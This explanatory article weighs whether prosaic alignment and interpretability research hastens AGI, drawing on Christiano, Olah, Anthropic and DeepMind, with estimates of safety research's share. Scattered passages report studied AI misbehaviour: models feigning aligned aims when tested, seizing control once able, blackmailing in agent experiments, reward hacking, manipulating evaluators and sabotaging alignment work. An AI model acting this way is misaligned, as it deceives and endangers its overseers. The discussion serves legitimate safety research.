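# Whether alignment and interpretability research speeds up the building of AGI

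## What prosaic alignment and interpretability are, and how they could help build AGI

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they fear that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Two branches of the field deal directly with the kind of AI that companies are building today. Prosaic alignment trains and tests AI models so that they behave as people want, and mechanistic interpretability studies the inner workings of trained models to find out how they produce their outputs. Critics, including some who also fear a catastrophe, argue that both branches help companies build more powerful AI and so hasten the arrival of the very capable AI that worries the researchers.

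### AGI and the current way of building AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though researchers disagree about the details. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compared AI with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, including reading, mathematics, memory and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Companies have released much stronger models since.

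Google DeepMind's researchers chose a harder comparison, measuring AI against people who are skilled at the task, as the writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* On their scale, "competent" AGI outperforms half of these people, "expert" AGI outperforms 90% of them, and superintelligent AI outperforms everyone. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general either. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The exact threshold matters fairly little for the effects of safety research, since a discovery that makes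 models broadly more capable moves them closer to all of these thresholds.

AI researchers use "capabilities" to mean what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. A model that can write a working computer virus has that capability even if it refuses every request for one.

Developers build nearly all leading AI systems with one general method, which researchers call the current paradigm. They train a large neural network using a great deal of data and computing power, without a theory of how the result works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the method. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the network's outputs are and adjusts the weights to make the next outputs a little less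 wrong. The network learns the task this way, without anyone writing rules for it. Most leading models use a layout called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the network draw on the parts of its input that matter most for the current step.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict how text continues by working through an enormous body of it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers refine the base model with examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly, or from a learned model of which answers people prefer. Using a learned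 model of people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Until recently, most progress came from making pretraining bigger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. This shift matters to the dispute about safety research because most prosaic alignment work also happens in post-training.

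Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company's developers do not understand how their models do most of the things they do. Engineers chose the training process, which then set the models' weights.

### Prosaic alignment

The word "prosaic" describes the AI, not the research. In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that people build by adding computing power and data to the kinds of learning methods they already have, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the work of making that kind of AI do what people intend, without waiting for new insight into intelligence. Christiano claimed only a "reasonable" probability that prosaic AGI would be built, by which he meant above 10%. Some other researchers at the time thought that such a system would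 probably be impossible to align, and that the field first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

Christiano illustrated the problem with an imaginary company run by a reinforcement learning system. The system is rewarded for profit, which is easy to calculate, so the training works. A powerful enough version would make better and cheaper goods, but it would also lobby governments, manipulate people and extort money wherever those tactics were profitable. Its shareholders might not want it to use those tactics, but nobody knew how to specify a reward for what they did want. Prosaic alignment tries to solve this problem. The best-known attempt is RLHF, which replaces a formula for good behaviour with people's judgements of examples.

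The work has since grown into an industrial activity. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) classes most of it as "iterative alignment", which it describes as nudging base models by optimising their output, and puts the number of full-time staff at more than 500 "in some sense". That qualification is warranted because these people work mostly in the AI companies' post-training teams, which also turn base models into products that customers will pay for. Teams whose official task is safety are small by comparison. Arb Research estimated that they made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compared.

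The definitions of capabilities and alignment research already overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide mainly for capabilities researchers, defines capabilities work as improving and expanding what AI systems can do, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and consistent with human values. Reliability serves both aims, because a model that consistently does the same sensible thing is safer than an erratic one and also better at its job. Other parts of prosaic alignment have less obvious commercial use. Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of virology, from trained models. Others have two models debate a question to help a human judge assess an answer that would be too hard to check alone.

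### Mechanistic interpretability

Training a neural network doesn't reveal how it works, and interpretability researchers try to find out. Mechanistic interpretability researchers reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in which the researcher divides the network into simpler parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. If the test fails, either the hypothesis or the division was wrong, and the researcher starts again. In a different approach, researchers start with a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and search the network for traces of it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input. Probes take little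 compute, but they pick up correlations, so a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information the probe finds.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of successful interpretability. It studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found a neuron in one of the later layers that responds to cars. The researchers worked out how the neuron detects cars by reading the weights that lead into it from earlier neurons, which respond to simpler things such as wheels and car windows. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative, and there is a separate weight for each position within a small patch of the image. The weights showed that the car neuron fires when there are windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom, which is an algorithm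 for recognising cars that no programmer wrote.

In the next layer, the network no longer has a dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets the network use fewer neurons, since later layers can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition is a serious obstacle for researchers. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 relations that nobody can examine one at a time.

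One way to test such an explanation is to rebuild the neurons from it. The same team did this for a simpler family of neurons, which respond to curves. They set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test, and it matters to whether interpretability speeds up the building of AGI, because a person who can rebuild a component may also be able to improve it.

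Language models contain components like this too. One is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and predicts that whatever followed it then will come next. The interpretability company Goodfire traced how Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

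Sharkey and colleagues list several reasons to want such knowledge, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, predicting how they will act in new situations, and improving how models are trained and run. Their examples also include designing better networks. Critics say interpretability could help build stronger AI, and researchers in the field count this among their own aims.

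### Side effects and how to count them

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. A capabilities externality is a gain in AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. For example, if a team trains a model to stop stating falsehoods and it becomes more accurate in general, it also becomes a better research assistant. Such gains can help safety as well as harm it. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an online AI safety textbook, gives the example of language models, which become better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable but may also become better at deceiving people.

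Few projects have no side effects, so many researchers ask for differential progress, which means advancing safety more than the same work advances capabilities. A clear example would be a method that makes a model far better at flagging unfamiliar inputs without changing its performance on ordinary ones. In *AI alignment topics*, a note on what research he would fund, Paul Christiano made differential progress a condition for funding. The condition is fairly permissive, because a project can advance capabilities and bring AGI closer while still meeting it. The textbook's version, called differential technological development, is stricter and requires both speeding up the safety features and slowing down the dangerous ones.

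Either standard has to compare a piece of work with what would have happened without it. The difference is the work's counterfactual effect. If a safety team publishes a training trick that a product team elsewhere would have found four months later, the publication brings the trick forward by four months, however widely companies go on to use it. It would probably bring AGI forward by less than that, because AGI depends on many other things that the trick does not speed up. Safety gains need the same discount, since somebody else might have made those a little later too.

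### Five routes from safety research to AGI

Safety work could speed up the arrival of AGI in at least five ways.

- It makes models more useful and so more profitable. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions and seldom embarrasses them, and the revenue helps to pay for the next, larger model.
- Its findings suggest better designs. Whoever learns how a component of a network works, or where it breaks down, has a hint about what to build next.
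- Its tools make development faster. An instrument that shows why a model lies can also show an engineer why it gets its sums wrong.
- Its people and organisations build the models. Researchers who join an AI company for the sake of safety may end up working on its main product, or may start a company of their own.
- Its existence makes the enterprise look responsible. This is normalisation: a respected safety team can make its employer, and the current paradigm with it, appear acceptable or inevitable to recruits, regulators and the public.

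The routes through usefulness, designs and tools depend on research that works, at least in part. The routes through staffing and reputation don't, because a company gains a skilled engineer or a good reputation even if the safety research fails. The remedies also differ, since a researcher can keep a finding about network design private, but secrecy doesn't stop the researcher's presence from improving the employer's reputation.

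How much these routes speed up AGI is a separate question from whether the safety gained is worth the speed-up. Two people may agree that a technique will bring AGI forward by three months but disagree about whether anyone should have developed it, because one expects it to keep AGI under human control and the other expects it to fail on systems more capable than the ones it was tested on. Evidence about revenue, hiring or the origins of particular designs can narrow disagreement about the size of the speed-up. Whether the speed-up is worth it also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be and what people would have done with the extra time.

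## Why researchers choose to work on the current kind of AI

The best-known advocates of prosaic alignment and interpretability accept that their research may speed up AI somewhat, but they also take the danger from AI seriously. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The two disagree about which research could prevent that.

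### Starting with the AI that people may actually build

Christiano argued in 2016 that if AGI might come from existing methods, researchers can study how to align it before anyone builds it. He thought having the finished system to experiment on might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But such "prosaic AGI" by definition arrives without new insight into intelligence, so people who had no idea how to align it beforehand would probably still have none afterwards.

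Christiano also put an upper limit on what researchers lose by starting before they know the details. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on the network's layout, and the most likely layout has a probability of one in four. Researchers who prepare for that layout waste their work three times out of four, so knowing the layout in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely option.

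If AGI arrives early, there is also less time to prepare for it. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AGI comes within 15 years as it does if AGI comes later. On that guess, early AGI would account for about 70% of the expected value of present work even if its probability were only one in five (0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). Early AGI is also more likely to be prosaic, because researchers will have had less time to invent a different method.

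Some researchers thought prosaic AGI was impossible to align. Christiano saw that possibility as a reason to study it, because if they were right, the world would need to know. People could not build it first and catch up on safety afterwards, so they would have to agree not to build it. He doubted that AI researchers would seriously consider another approach without strong evidence that the current one could not be made safe.

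Christiano's premise has held up well, since the leading models still come from the current paradigm. His argument shows that the problem is important, but it doesn't cover the side effects of working on it, and a project that addresses the right problem can still advance capabilities more than safety.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers made a similar bet nine years later. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and a theory with stronger guarantees might not be ready by then. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of safety measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training process.

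Shah and colleagues consider two ways their assumption could fail. If current methods stop producing progress, much of their research will lose its relevance, but much of the danger will also disappear. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer fit, and they will have to rethink them while AI keeps advancing. They think a replacement is unlikely soon, partly because the current paradigm already has the experts and the capital, and because its steady progress weakens the incentive to invest in anything else. Critics who accuse safety research of normalisation could answer that safety work designed for the current paradigm adds to its advantage over alternatives. Shah and colleagues do recommend some research that would take longer to produce results, including agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it should reason.

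### Why Christiano began with RLHF

In 2023, Christiano justified his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 by arguing that somebody had to get a simple version of training AI on expensive human judgements working before researchers could solve problems that depended on it. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Christiano was already interested in more ambitious methods that also involve learning from expensive judgements, such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them supervise a more capable AI.

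A working version lets researchers observe failures that they could previously only predict. Warnings that RLHF will eventually teach models to mislead their evaluators will persuade few people if nobody has built an RLHF system. Building one might also show that the prediction was wrong. Christiano thought that the safety community was giving too much weight to weak arguments about what would happen, and that much of the older alignment research mattered only if RLHF turned out to need an impractical amount of human feedback.

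Later proposals also reuse RLHF's components, especially a learned model of what an overseer would approve of. Debate between models builds on it directly. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its work on Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles, would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF. Christiano was more cautious about iterated amplification in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, saying that even if it isn't the answer to AI safety, some of its subproblems will probably matter for whatever is.

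Christiano also wanted alignment researchers to gain engineering experience. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thinks people can make complicated systems work by taking small steps and learning from each one. He also thinks some of the plans Yudkowsky dismisses are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. A field that avoided everything useful to AI companies would have little practice at putting its ideas into real systems when it needed to.

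One objection is that RLHF hides problems. A model that has learned to avoid bad-looking answers may still give bad answers that look fine, and its developers may stop searching for a deeper solution. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately use a weak overseer and have a stronger one check what it missed, which makes the hidden failures easier to study. He doubted that leaving superficial problems unsolved would force companies to find deep solutions, because they had plenty of cruder fixes.

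Christiano acknowledged that these arguments do not justify everything that improves RLHF. He wanted each project to help with an important failure, such as a model not telling its users something it "knows", or human judges being unable to check an answer easily. He also thought that somebody else would have developed RLHF eventually, and guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. If so, the benefits of his work were smaller too, since safety researchers would have had RLHF to study anyway.

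### What interpretability could add

Training on human judgements depends on what people can see of a model's behaviour, and two models can behave identically for different reasons. One may have the aims its developers intended, while the other has different aims and pretends to share them whenever it is tested. Anthropic thinks that telling these models apart is nearly impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability, because the difference should show up in the computations behind the behaviour. The company hopes to inspect models much as programmers review code, by reading it for faults as well as running it.

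Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Chris Olah as one of the first people to try to systematically study the inside of neural networks, which were long thought impenetrable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives Olah's reasons for this work. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, and warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

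Olah mainly hoped that developers would audit a model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, throw it away and try again. His team, then at OpenAI, tested its progress with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network got wrong. Hubinger added that auditing would help most if the AI wasn't actively deceiving the tools.

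Olah also hoped to change how people build AI. Developers mostly try many techniques and keep whichever score best. If they understood why their models worked, they could design them deliberately and better anticipate where they might fail. Olah compared AI development to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when that analysis is missing. Olah founded *Distill*, a machine-learning journal, partly so that researchers could build careers on explaining models instead of achieving record scores.

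Hubinger wrote that interpretability research would probably speed up AI capabilities. Olah's defence was that if deliberate design beats automated trial and error, AI progress speeds up, but the field also moves to a method that makes alignment easier. If trial and error stays ahead, interpretability causes no such speed-up, and developers can still use it for auditing.

One reader of Hubinger's account pointed out that interpretability research could lead to better models that nobody understands. Researchers might explain the current models well enough to tell engineers which designs are worth trying, and the engineers would then search that smaller set by trial and error. This outcome is plausible enough to take seriously, because engineers can use the findings without designing models deliberately. Olah answered that he expected interpretability to bring substantial benefits before it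 sped up capabilities, because deliberate design was so far behind.

Two of Olah's other hopes were more speculative. Developers could reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer itself, although the model might learn only to look right to the interpretability tools. They could also build "microscope AI", which would learn about the world without acting in it. People would read the knowledge out of the network and decide for themselves what to do. Olah conceded that such systems would probably struggle to compete with AI that acts on its own.

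All of these hopes depend on interpretability continuing to work as models improve. Olah expected it to become easier for a while, because stronger networks seemed to form clearer concepts. The image classifier InceptionV1, for example, was easier to understand than the older and weaker AlexNet. Beyond roughly human ability, he thought, networks might start using concepts that are clear but alien to people. In 2025 Shah and colleagues still described the field as "quite nascent". They could not yet use it to catch misaligned systems that try to pass tests. DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards more immediately practical goals that year.

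### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

Anthropic was founded largely on the belief that safety researchers must work with frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It gives four reasons. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic adds that outside access to models is not enough for research on interpretability or training, so it needs to develop models itself.

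Anthropic admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research could then speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 but didn't begin releasing it until the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case in 2023. He called the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy and said OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but he also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities. Critics regard such arguments as an excuse for companies to build what they wanted to build anyway. Anthropic's more recent Frontier Safety Roadmap assumes rapid progress in capabilities and lists alignment among the areas that must improve quickly and dramatically.

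In 2026 a researcher tested the claim on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using a language model to classify each by whether its central result depended on a frontier model. The model classified 477 of them.

| Group | Weaker models, or none, were enough | Stronger models helped | A frontier model was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 contributions | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
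| The 96 most cited, adjusted for age | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Contributions involving frontier AI companies | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, is one of the 13 contributions that needed a frontier model. It has a model reason about written safety rules before answering, and OpenAI demonstrated it on o1, a reasoning model then at the frontier. A 2022 paper that defined reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what people wanted, used mathematical proofs and needed no AI model. Experiments on AI agents that resort to blackmail fell in between. The experiments included frontier models, but DeepSeek-R1, which was not one, also blackmailed in 79% of the main trials.

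The need for stronger models varies a good deal between branches of the field. Weaker models, or none, were enough for 86.5% of the interpretability contributions and all 43 theory contributions. Stronger models helped most often in research that tests what AI systems can do, which makes sense because those researchers want to know about the strongest systems.

The figures have weaknesses. When the researcher checked ten verdicts by hand, only five matched exactly, although the other five were off by just one step and none of those five involved the frontier category. The collection also leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies, which probably depends most on frontier models.

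A model well behind today's frontier may have been at the frontier a few years ago. The share of contributions that could be made with weaker models, or none, fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, perhaps because capable chat models had given researchers something new to study, and has stayed fairly flat since. Safety researchers therefore seem to have benefited from past progress without needing the newest model for most of their work. This weakens the case for racing to the frontier for safety's sake and suggests that researchers would have plenty to do during a pause.

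Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, in which they could observe realistic forms of deception. Past papers can't test that expectation or settle what researchers will need later, because they were written without such systems.

### Whether the approach can work beyond human ability

Prosaic research loses most of its justification if its methods cannot control systems far more capable than people. In an agenda for aligning machine learning, Taylor (2016) argued that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy, since a more capable system might.

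Christiano expects simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties, possibly fatal ones. People struggle to judge the consequences of a very capable AI's proposals. The AI might also behave well until it could seize control, and then seize it too quickly for anyone to correct the AI. If nobody can fix these failures, RLHF's apparent benefits for long-term safety are mostly illusory and any speed-up only does harm. Christiano grants that this would be a powerful argument against RLHF, but he doubts that the failures are impossible to fix.

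Christiano's first reason for doubt is that almost all the arguments that the approach must fail apply only after AI passes human level, and it isn't clear how far after. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he explained that this depends partly on when people judge the AI's work. If an AI writes emails for someone who judges each one before sending it, the AI may soon know better than the user which email will get a good response. If the user waits for the reply, or looks back after three years of friendship with the recipient, the emails are easier to judge, but the AI has had more opportunity to manipulate the signs of success. Christiano thought that AI might transform the world before it regularly did work that people couldn't evaluate.

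He also thinks it is an open question whether models will become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. He finds this plausible given the existing arguments, but does not think they can justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. He also does not accept that researchers will be unable to improve RLHF fundamentally, for example by giving human judges AI assistants.

Researchers who favour theory first, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reply that success without understanding is a poor basis for trust. In one of their examples, a neural network that learns to predict whether mathematical statements are true may predict well, but its developers will have learned little about how to reason about unproved statements. If researchers understood such reasoning, they could design an AI whose steps they can follow and justify. Without that understanding, they may fix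 each failure they see without fixing its cause.

Christiano told Filan that he would rather work on a concrete alignment problem until he needed a better theory of, say, optimisation. By then he would know what the theory had to do. Someone who sets out to understand optimisation in general can learn many interesting things without knowing which of them matter for alignment. He did not think the theory-first approach was crazy, and he said it might suit some other sciences better.

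Starting with concrete problems works only if researchers can learn something about future models from experiments on today's. Critics doubt that they can. For instance, a future AI might keep notes on the internet, which would put part of its reasoning outside the network that interpretability tools examine. Christiano replied that researchers can look for such failures in advance and prefer methods that have no particular reason to break just as AI becomes dangerous. But he broadly agreed that RLHF and interpretability offer little help if well-aligned models become part of a larger system that isn't aligned.

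Shah and colleagues aim at AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They don't claim to have a method for superintelligence, but hope that aligned systems at one level will help to align the next. This plan requires models that share their developers' goals. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it wouldn't make the model do its best work on aligning its successor, and people might not notice if it sabotaged the research.

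If alignment turns out to be impossible, Anthropic says it would use its research to show this and to argue for halting the development of dangerous AI. In 2016, Christiano also counted such evidence as a benefit. But Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, the research would seem to be succeeding while it sped up AI, and evidence that alignment is impossible might come too late to be useful.

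## Estimating how much safety research speeds up AI

Christiano thinks that safety research speeds up AI too little to matter much when researchers choose their projects. He set out his arithmetic in a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by researchers at the AI company Conjecture. The post called it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards AGI, at least for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI leads to catastrophe. Christiano agreed that faster AI was generally bad, but wanted critics to quantify the effect.

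### Christiano's three numbers

His model has three quantities.

- A is the number of researchers working to prevent an AI catastrophe, as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much these researchers advance capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
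- C is the harm of bringing AI forward by a month, divided by the good of an extra month of safety progress. He guessed 10.

C is greater than 1 because safety research isn't the only thing that prepares the world for AI. If safety research is one of ten equally useful kinds of preparation, losing a month of all ten is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research alone.

At the higher guess for A, safety researchers are 10% of AI researchers. If each contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a researcher who works on them directly (B), then while the safety field makes a month's progress, it also adds 1% of a month's capabilities progress, or about seven hours. If each of those hours does as much harm as ten hours of safety progress do good (C), the harm cancels about three days of the month's safety progress. The ratio of harm to benefit is A × B × C, here 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 =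 0.1. With A at 1%, it is 0.01.

Safety research breaks even when the ratio reaches 1. With C fixed at 10, the ratio depends on the other two numbers as follows.

| | B = 10% | B = 100% | B = 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A = 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Christiano said that many people in the safety community put B at about 100% of a capabilities researcher's contribution, and at about ten times that contribution for good alignment work. He granted that side effects would be worth thinking about if B were 100%, and would become a major consideration if it were ten times that. If A and B were both 10%, C would have to be 100 to break even.

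He thought that further corrections mostly lowered the ratio. He believed capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings AGI closer, and the rest comes from things like cheaper computing power, experience with products and a growing pool of trained people. He estimated the harm at about 1% of the benefit. He also guessed that giving up 30% of possible safety topics to avoid side effects would hurt at least two to four times as much as shrinking every topic evenly, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

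In another discussion, Christiano estimated that adding 10% more people to capabilities work might speed up progress by only 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters so much. He estimated that a safety field of the same size that never worried about side effects would speed up progress by less than 1%, where 1% over ten years is about five weeks.

### Safety's share of AI research

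Of the three numbers, A is the easiest to check. A 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into classes such as AI safety, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classed 4.2% as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, when one of the three conferences had yet to take place. The largest groups among the 2,328 safety papers were interpretability, with 657, and alignment training, with 457. Together they made up 2.0% of all accepted papers.

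Silva (2026) made a similar count in *Whose Safety?* to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva's count covers 69,290 papers and adds conferences on language processing and AI ethics. The two counts nearly agree for 2025, with safety research at 6.4% of papers in Silva's and 6.1% in the other.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, covers far more than the leading conferences. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that staff first labelled articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to imitate those judgements, and trained a classifier on the labels that the rules produced. The definition of safety is deliberately broad and includes robustness, explainability and bias. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles in English from 2018 to 2023, or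 2% of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, the country figures in ETO's *AI safety* tables imply about 56,000 safety articles, which would be 3% of the roughly 1.85 million AI articles implied by ETO's figures for AI as a whole.

ETO compares safety research with everything published about AI, so it finds a smaller share than the recent conference counts do, despite its broader definition of safety. Roughly a tenth of that research concerns medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and most of it probably does little to bring AGI closer. The leading conferences make a better comparison for Christiano's purpose, but the counts of their papers include too much as safety, since he meant only people who work on catastrophic risks. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the counters could retrieve, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation,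 programme or funder. If only papers with such a link are counted, safety's share in 2026 falls from 8.3% to about 1.3%.

Published papers are a poor guide to how companies divide their effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classed 383 of 2,157 generative AI papers from five large companies (18%) as work on safety or reliability. That is well above Arb Research's estimate that safety teams made up under 5% of staff. Both figures could be right, because a company can publish its safety findings while keeping the methods behind its products secret. Neither figure includes training runs that a company never describes.

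Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of research posts from OpenAI and Anthropic and papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of Anthropic's output had fallen steadily, but perhaps only because its product teams had begun to publish more. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* pointed out that companies would also argue that safety is built into all their work.

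Counting people avoids some of these problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. An A of 1% or less is more plausible than 10%, which would mean there were only 6,000 AI researchers in the world. Two conferences alone accepted nearly 12,000 papers in 2026. The share could be higher among the people who work on the most advanced models.

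The harm ratio does not grow in proportion to the safety field. When more people work on safety, a month of safety progress is worth more relative to other preparation, so C falls as A rises.

### What an average leaves out

Christiano disagrees with other safety researchers mainly about B, which nobody can count in the same way. He thinks most AI progress has come from spending money on bigger models, and that the field pays too much attention to clever ideas. Safety researchers have many such ideas, but on this view most hardly affect the pace of progress. One reader objected that some of the most valuable ideas had come from safety researchers, including Christiano's own early work on human feedback.

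An average can also hide a rare, very large contribution. If 99 safety projects do nothing for capabilities and the hundredth contributes as much as ten capabilities researchers, B still averages 10%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of $10 billion of extra investment in AI, while Christiano thought its release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Even Christiano's figure is large compared with his general estimate, which implies that a decade of work by the entire safety field brings AGI forward by five weeks or less. How much of ChatGPT's effect is due to safety research depends on how much RLHF contributed to its success, and Christiano thinks RLHF contributed modestly.

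B also varies with the kind of work. Christiano expects side effects from research that makes models more reliable or truthful, because errors keep companies from using AI for many tasks. He thinks the effect of interpretability on capabilities varies but is often far from zero. Another safety researcher disagreed with him, arguing that making AI more valuable is different from making it more capable. For instance, training an image classifier to withstand deliberately misleading pictures makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. If B counts only gains in capability, it is smaller, but it leaves out the effects of whatever companies do with the extra revenue.

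Christiano's B covers only acceleration that is a side effect of safety research. He thinks safety-minded people have sped up AI mainly on purpose, above all when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, and considers this a much bigger issue than side effects. Conjecture's researchers said deliberate acceleration was their main worry too. Another critic argued that helping to found AI companies should count as capabilities work, and that the safety community would then have done a very significant part of the last decade's capabilities work. Adding that work to the model would change the estimate far more than a better count of papers would.

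The model also assumes that all safety research reduces the danger. If only a tenth of it does, the ratio is ten times as high, and Christiano's 0.1 becomes 1. The benefit would shrink further if AI systems could soon redo today's safety research themselves. Christiano suspects that most people who call a safety project harmful actually think it doesn't help, and he would rather they argued about that directly.

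### Whether safety progress can make up for lost time

An older model, from Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), sets a stricter standard. It compares the research still needed to build any AGI with the research still needed to build one with values people would favour. Suppose the first requires 200 units and the second 2,000. A project must then produce more than ten units of safety research for each unit of AGI research to help. In the paper's example, a project that simulates a rat produces only six, so it does harm.

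This threshold depends on how much research of each kind remains, while Christiano's model compares a project's contribution with what everyone else is doing, so one unit of AGI research matters little if other people complete hundreds each year. The older model also assumes that the outcome depends entirely on which kind of research is finished first. In a later discussion, one of its authors called this the most controversial assumption and hoped it was false.

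In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI rejects the idea of trading some number of units of safety progress for one unit of capabilities progress, because some research takes a long time however many people work on it. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, while the other 100 consist of four pieces of serial work that take 25 years each. Those four pieces can be done at the same time, but alignment still takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away and a project brings it forward by two years, alignment won't be finished in time, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

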